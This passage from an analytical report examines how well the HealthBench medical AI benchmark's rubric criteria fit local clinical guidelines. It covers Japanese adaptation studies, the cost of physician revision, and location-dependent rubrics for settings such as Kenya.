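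*GAPS* (2025), which introduces rubrics generated from guidelines, similarly criticizes HealthBench for having no formal link between its criteria and medical evidence. But criteria without such a link can still agree with the evidence. *Position: Medical AI Neglects Real Treatment Outcomes* (2026) reports using a language model to compare all 1,135 criteria in HealthBench Professional, the later benchmark for clinicians, with guidelines. The researchers checked part of the model's work by hand.

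| Result of the check | Criteria |
|---|---|
| A guideline supports the criterion | 881 |
| The guideline doesn't cover it | 67 |
| The guideline contradicts it | 28 |
| The guideline reports a lack of evidence or consensus | 9 |
| The criterion isn't clinical, for example because it concerns formatting | 150 |

Guidelines supported 89% of the clinical criteria and contradicted about 3%. If the original HealthBench is similar, most of its criteria reflect more than their writers' personal habits. Comparing criteria with guidelines gives weaker evidence against regional bias, since a criterion can agree with an American guideline and conflict with a Japanese one.

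Weighting criteria by the strength of the evidence can also give essential advice too little weight. No ethical trial would randomly assign children with severe breathing trouble to stay away from hospital, so the evidence for sending them there may get a lower rating than the evidence for some minor drug. The advice to go to hospital should still carry far more weight.

Clinical guidelines are also unevenly distributed across regions. *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence* (2026) draws on 3,418 guideline documents in English, German and Chinese from North America, the UK, Germany, Australia, Japan, mainland China, Hong Kong, Taiwan and international organisations. The list includes no African, South Asian or Latin American country. A developer who generated criteria from this collection would have to rely on international guidelines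 for most of the world's malaria regions.

### Two studies of fit with Japan

The most detailed evidence on how well HealthBench fits a particular country comes from Japan. In *Filling the clinical gaps in the benchmark*, Hisada, Endo and colleagues (2025) translated all 5,000 conversations into Japanese and had GPT-4.1 answer them. They scored the answers against the original English criteria and compared the results with OpenAI's published English scores.

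| Score for GPT-4.1 | English | Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| All of HealthBench | 47.9 | 44.6 |
| Global health theme | 39.8 | 33.8 |
| Accuracy axis | 60.4 | 53.6 |
| Instruction-following axis | 63.1 | 39.5 |

The score fell most on the global health theme, as expected if local standards caused part of the decline. Translation may explain much of the rest. For example, if the original user wrote in Portuguese and a criterion required a reply in Portuguese, a good Japanese reply would fail it.

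In one example, GPT-4.1 recommended tofu and natto, a fermented soybean dish, as protein for someone with diabetes. The grader rejected the answer for not listing foods such as cottage cheese and Greek yogurt, but also noted that it didn't recommend more protein, which the same criterion required. The example is therefore not a clear case of foreign criteria penalising good local advice.

Hisada and colleagues also had Gemini 2.5 Flash judge whether each case suited Japan. It rated 82% of the conversations directly applicable but only 39% of the rubrics, and no physician checked the labels. They report the 39% as a share of criteria, but the counts add up to 5,000, the number of conversations, so Gemini apparently gave each rubric a single label. One unsuitable criterion could therefore be enough to keep a rubric from being rated directly applicable. With about ten criteria per rubric, and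 unsuitable ones spread at random, only about 9% of all criteria would need to change to produce the 39% figure.

*JHealthBench-L*, from some of the same researchers, is more reliable because physicians reviewed every criterion. GPT-5.5 searched Japanese sources and drafted changes to each case. For each criterion, a specialist then either accepted the draft, kept the plain translation, rewrote the criterion or deleted it. Two other physicians reviewed the result. The final set has 79 conversations between patients and a chatbot, with 1,022 criteria.

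The researchers scored 18 models with both the plain translation and the physicians' version. The models ranked similarly under both (Kendall's tau of 0.82, where 1 means identical rankings), but the grader's verdict changed on 17.7% of the criteria whose wording differed. Verdicts changed on 7.3% when the grader marked the same material again, so roughly 10 percentage points came from the revisions. Because some revisions corrected poor wording or mistakes in the original rubrics, local standards account for only part of the difference.

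Stable model rankings are weak evidence that a rubric is suitable for training, because a single wrong criterion can change which answer GRPO reinforces, even if errors in the criteria nearly cancel out over a whole benchmark.

### The options and their costs

The most thorough option is to write or revise rubrics in each country. In *JHealthBench-L*, the specialists rewrote only 4.4% of the criteria from scratch, so a good draft can save much of their time. At the rate Lyu and colleagues paid, revising 5,000 rubrics would cost about $10,800 per country, though finding physicians who know rural practice may be harder than paying them. *ClinConsensus* already has 2,500 local cases for China, and *Benchmarking Large Language Models and Clinicians Using Locally Generated Primary Healthcare Vignettes* draws on a pool of 5,107 clinical scenarios from Kenya.

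Criteria based on guidelines are easier to check and update. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) links each medical criterion to a record of its source, with the version, the recommendation and, where relevant, the region. When a guideline changes, software could find every criterion that depends on it. There would be many changes to make. Bergamaschi and colleagues, for example, generated test cases from updates to 140 topics in the US edition of *BMJ Best Practice* between December 2025 and September 2026.

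Someone still has to choose which guideline to use. Mutisya (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Clinical Benchmarking for Contextual Model Testing in Kenyan Primary Care*, uses Kenya's national guidelines to build questions for the country's smaller clinics. Yet a study cited in Qhala's *Beyond the Benchmark* found more than 90 guidelines in use in frontline care there. A national guideline may also recommend a test that a patient's nearest clinic has run out of. *One Patient, Many Contexts* (2025) argues that models must interpret guidelines in light of local diseases and resources.

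A developer could also make the criteria depend on a stated location. The same message about the feverish child would appear once with "We live in Oslo" and once with "We live in a village in western Kenya", each with its own rubric. The policy could then score well on both only by changing its advice. Comparing languages, as the *MIRA* study did with English and Chinese prompts, doesn't test whether advice changes with location, because people who share a language can live under very different health systems. The developer would have to write another rubric for every place, and a country's name may be too broad when malaria is common in one region and rare in another.

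The easiest option is to reward the model for asking about resources, with criteria such as "Asks how far the nearest clinic is". Physicians can write such criteria without knowing the local standard of care, but the model needs that knowledge to use the user's answer. The model may also learn to ask every user about distance and cost, including those who need to go to hospital immediately.

Conditional advice avoids some of this delay. An answer could name the danger signs, explain home care, and add, "If malaria is common where you live, or in a place she has travelled to, get her tested today." This answer would score 1.00 on both fever rubrics above without the parent having to reply. It works because most parents in a malaria region know they live in one. They are less likely to know which drug the national guideline recommends, so the model still has to supply that detail.

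The most practical approach is probably to take drugs and thresholds from guidelines whose region is recorded, have local physicians adjust them to what their clinics can offer, and reward the model for asking a question only when the answer would change its advice.

Local physicians would also need some control over how developers use their criteria. Adan and colleagues found that African contributors often supply data, language skills and test questions while institutions elsewhere control the computers and the evaluation rules. In a 2025 exercise run by several countries' AI safety institutes, Kenyan researchers wrote new tasks and translated test data into Kiswahili, but Singapore and the UK led the testing, and there is no record of Kenya running the models. Under a similar arrangement for health rubrics, a Kenyan physician could write the criterion "Advises a malaria test today" while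 a company abroad decided whether it was worth 10 points or 1.
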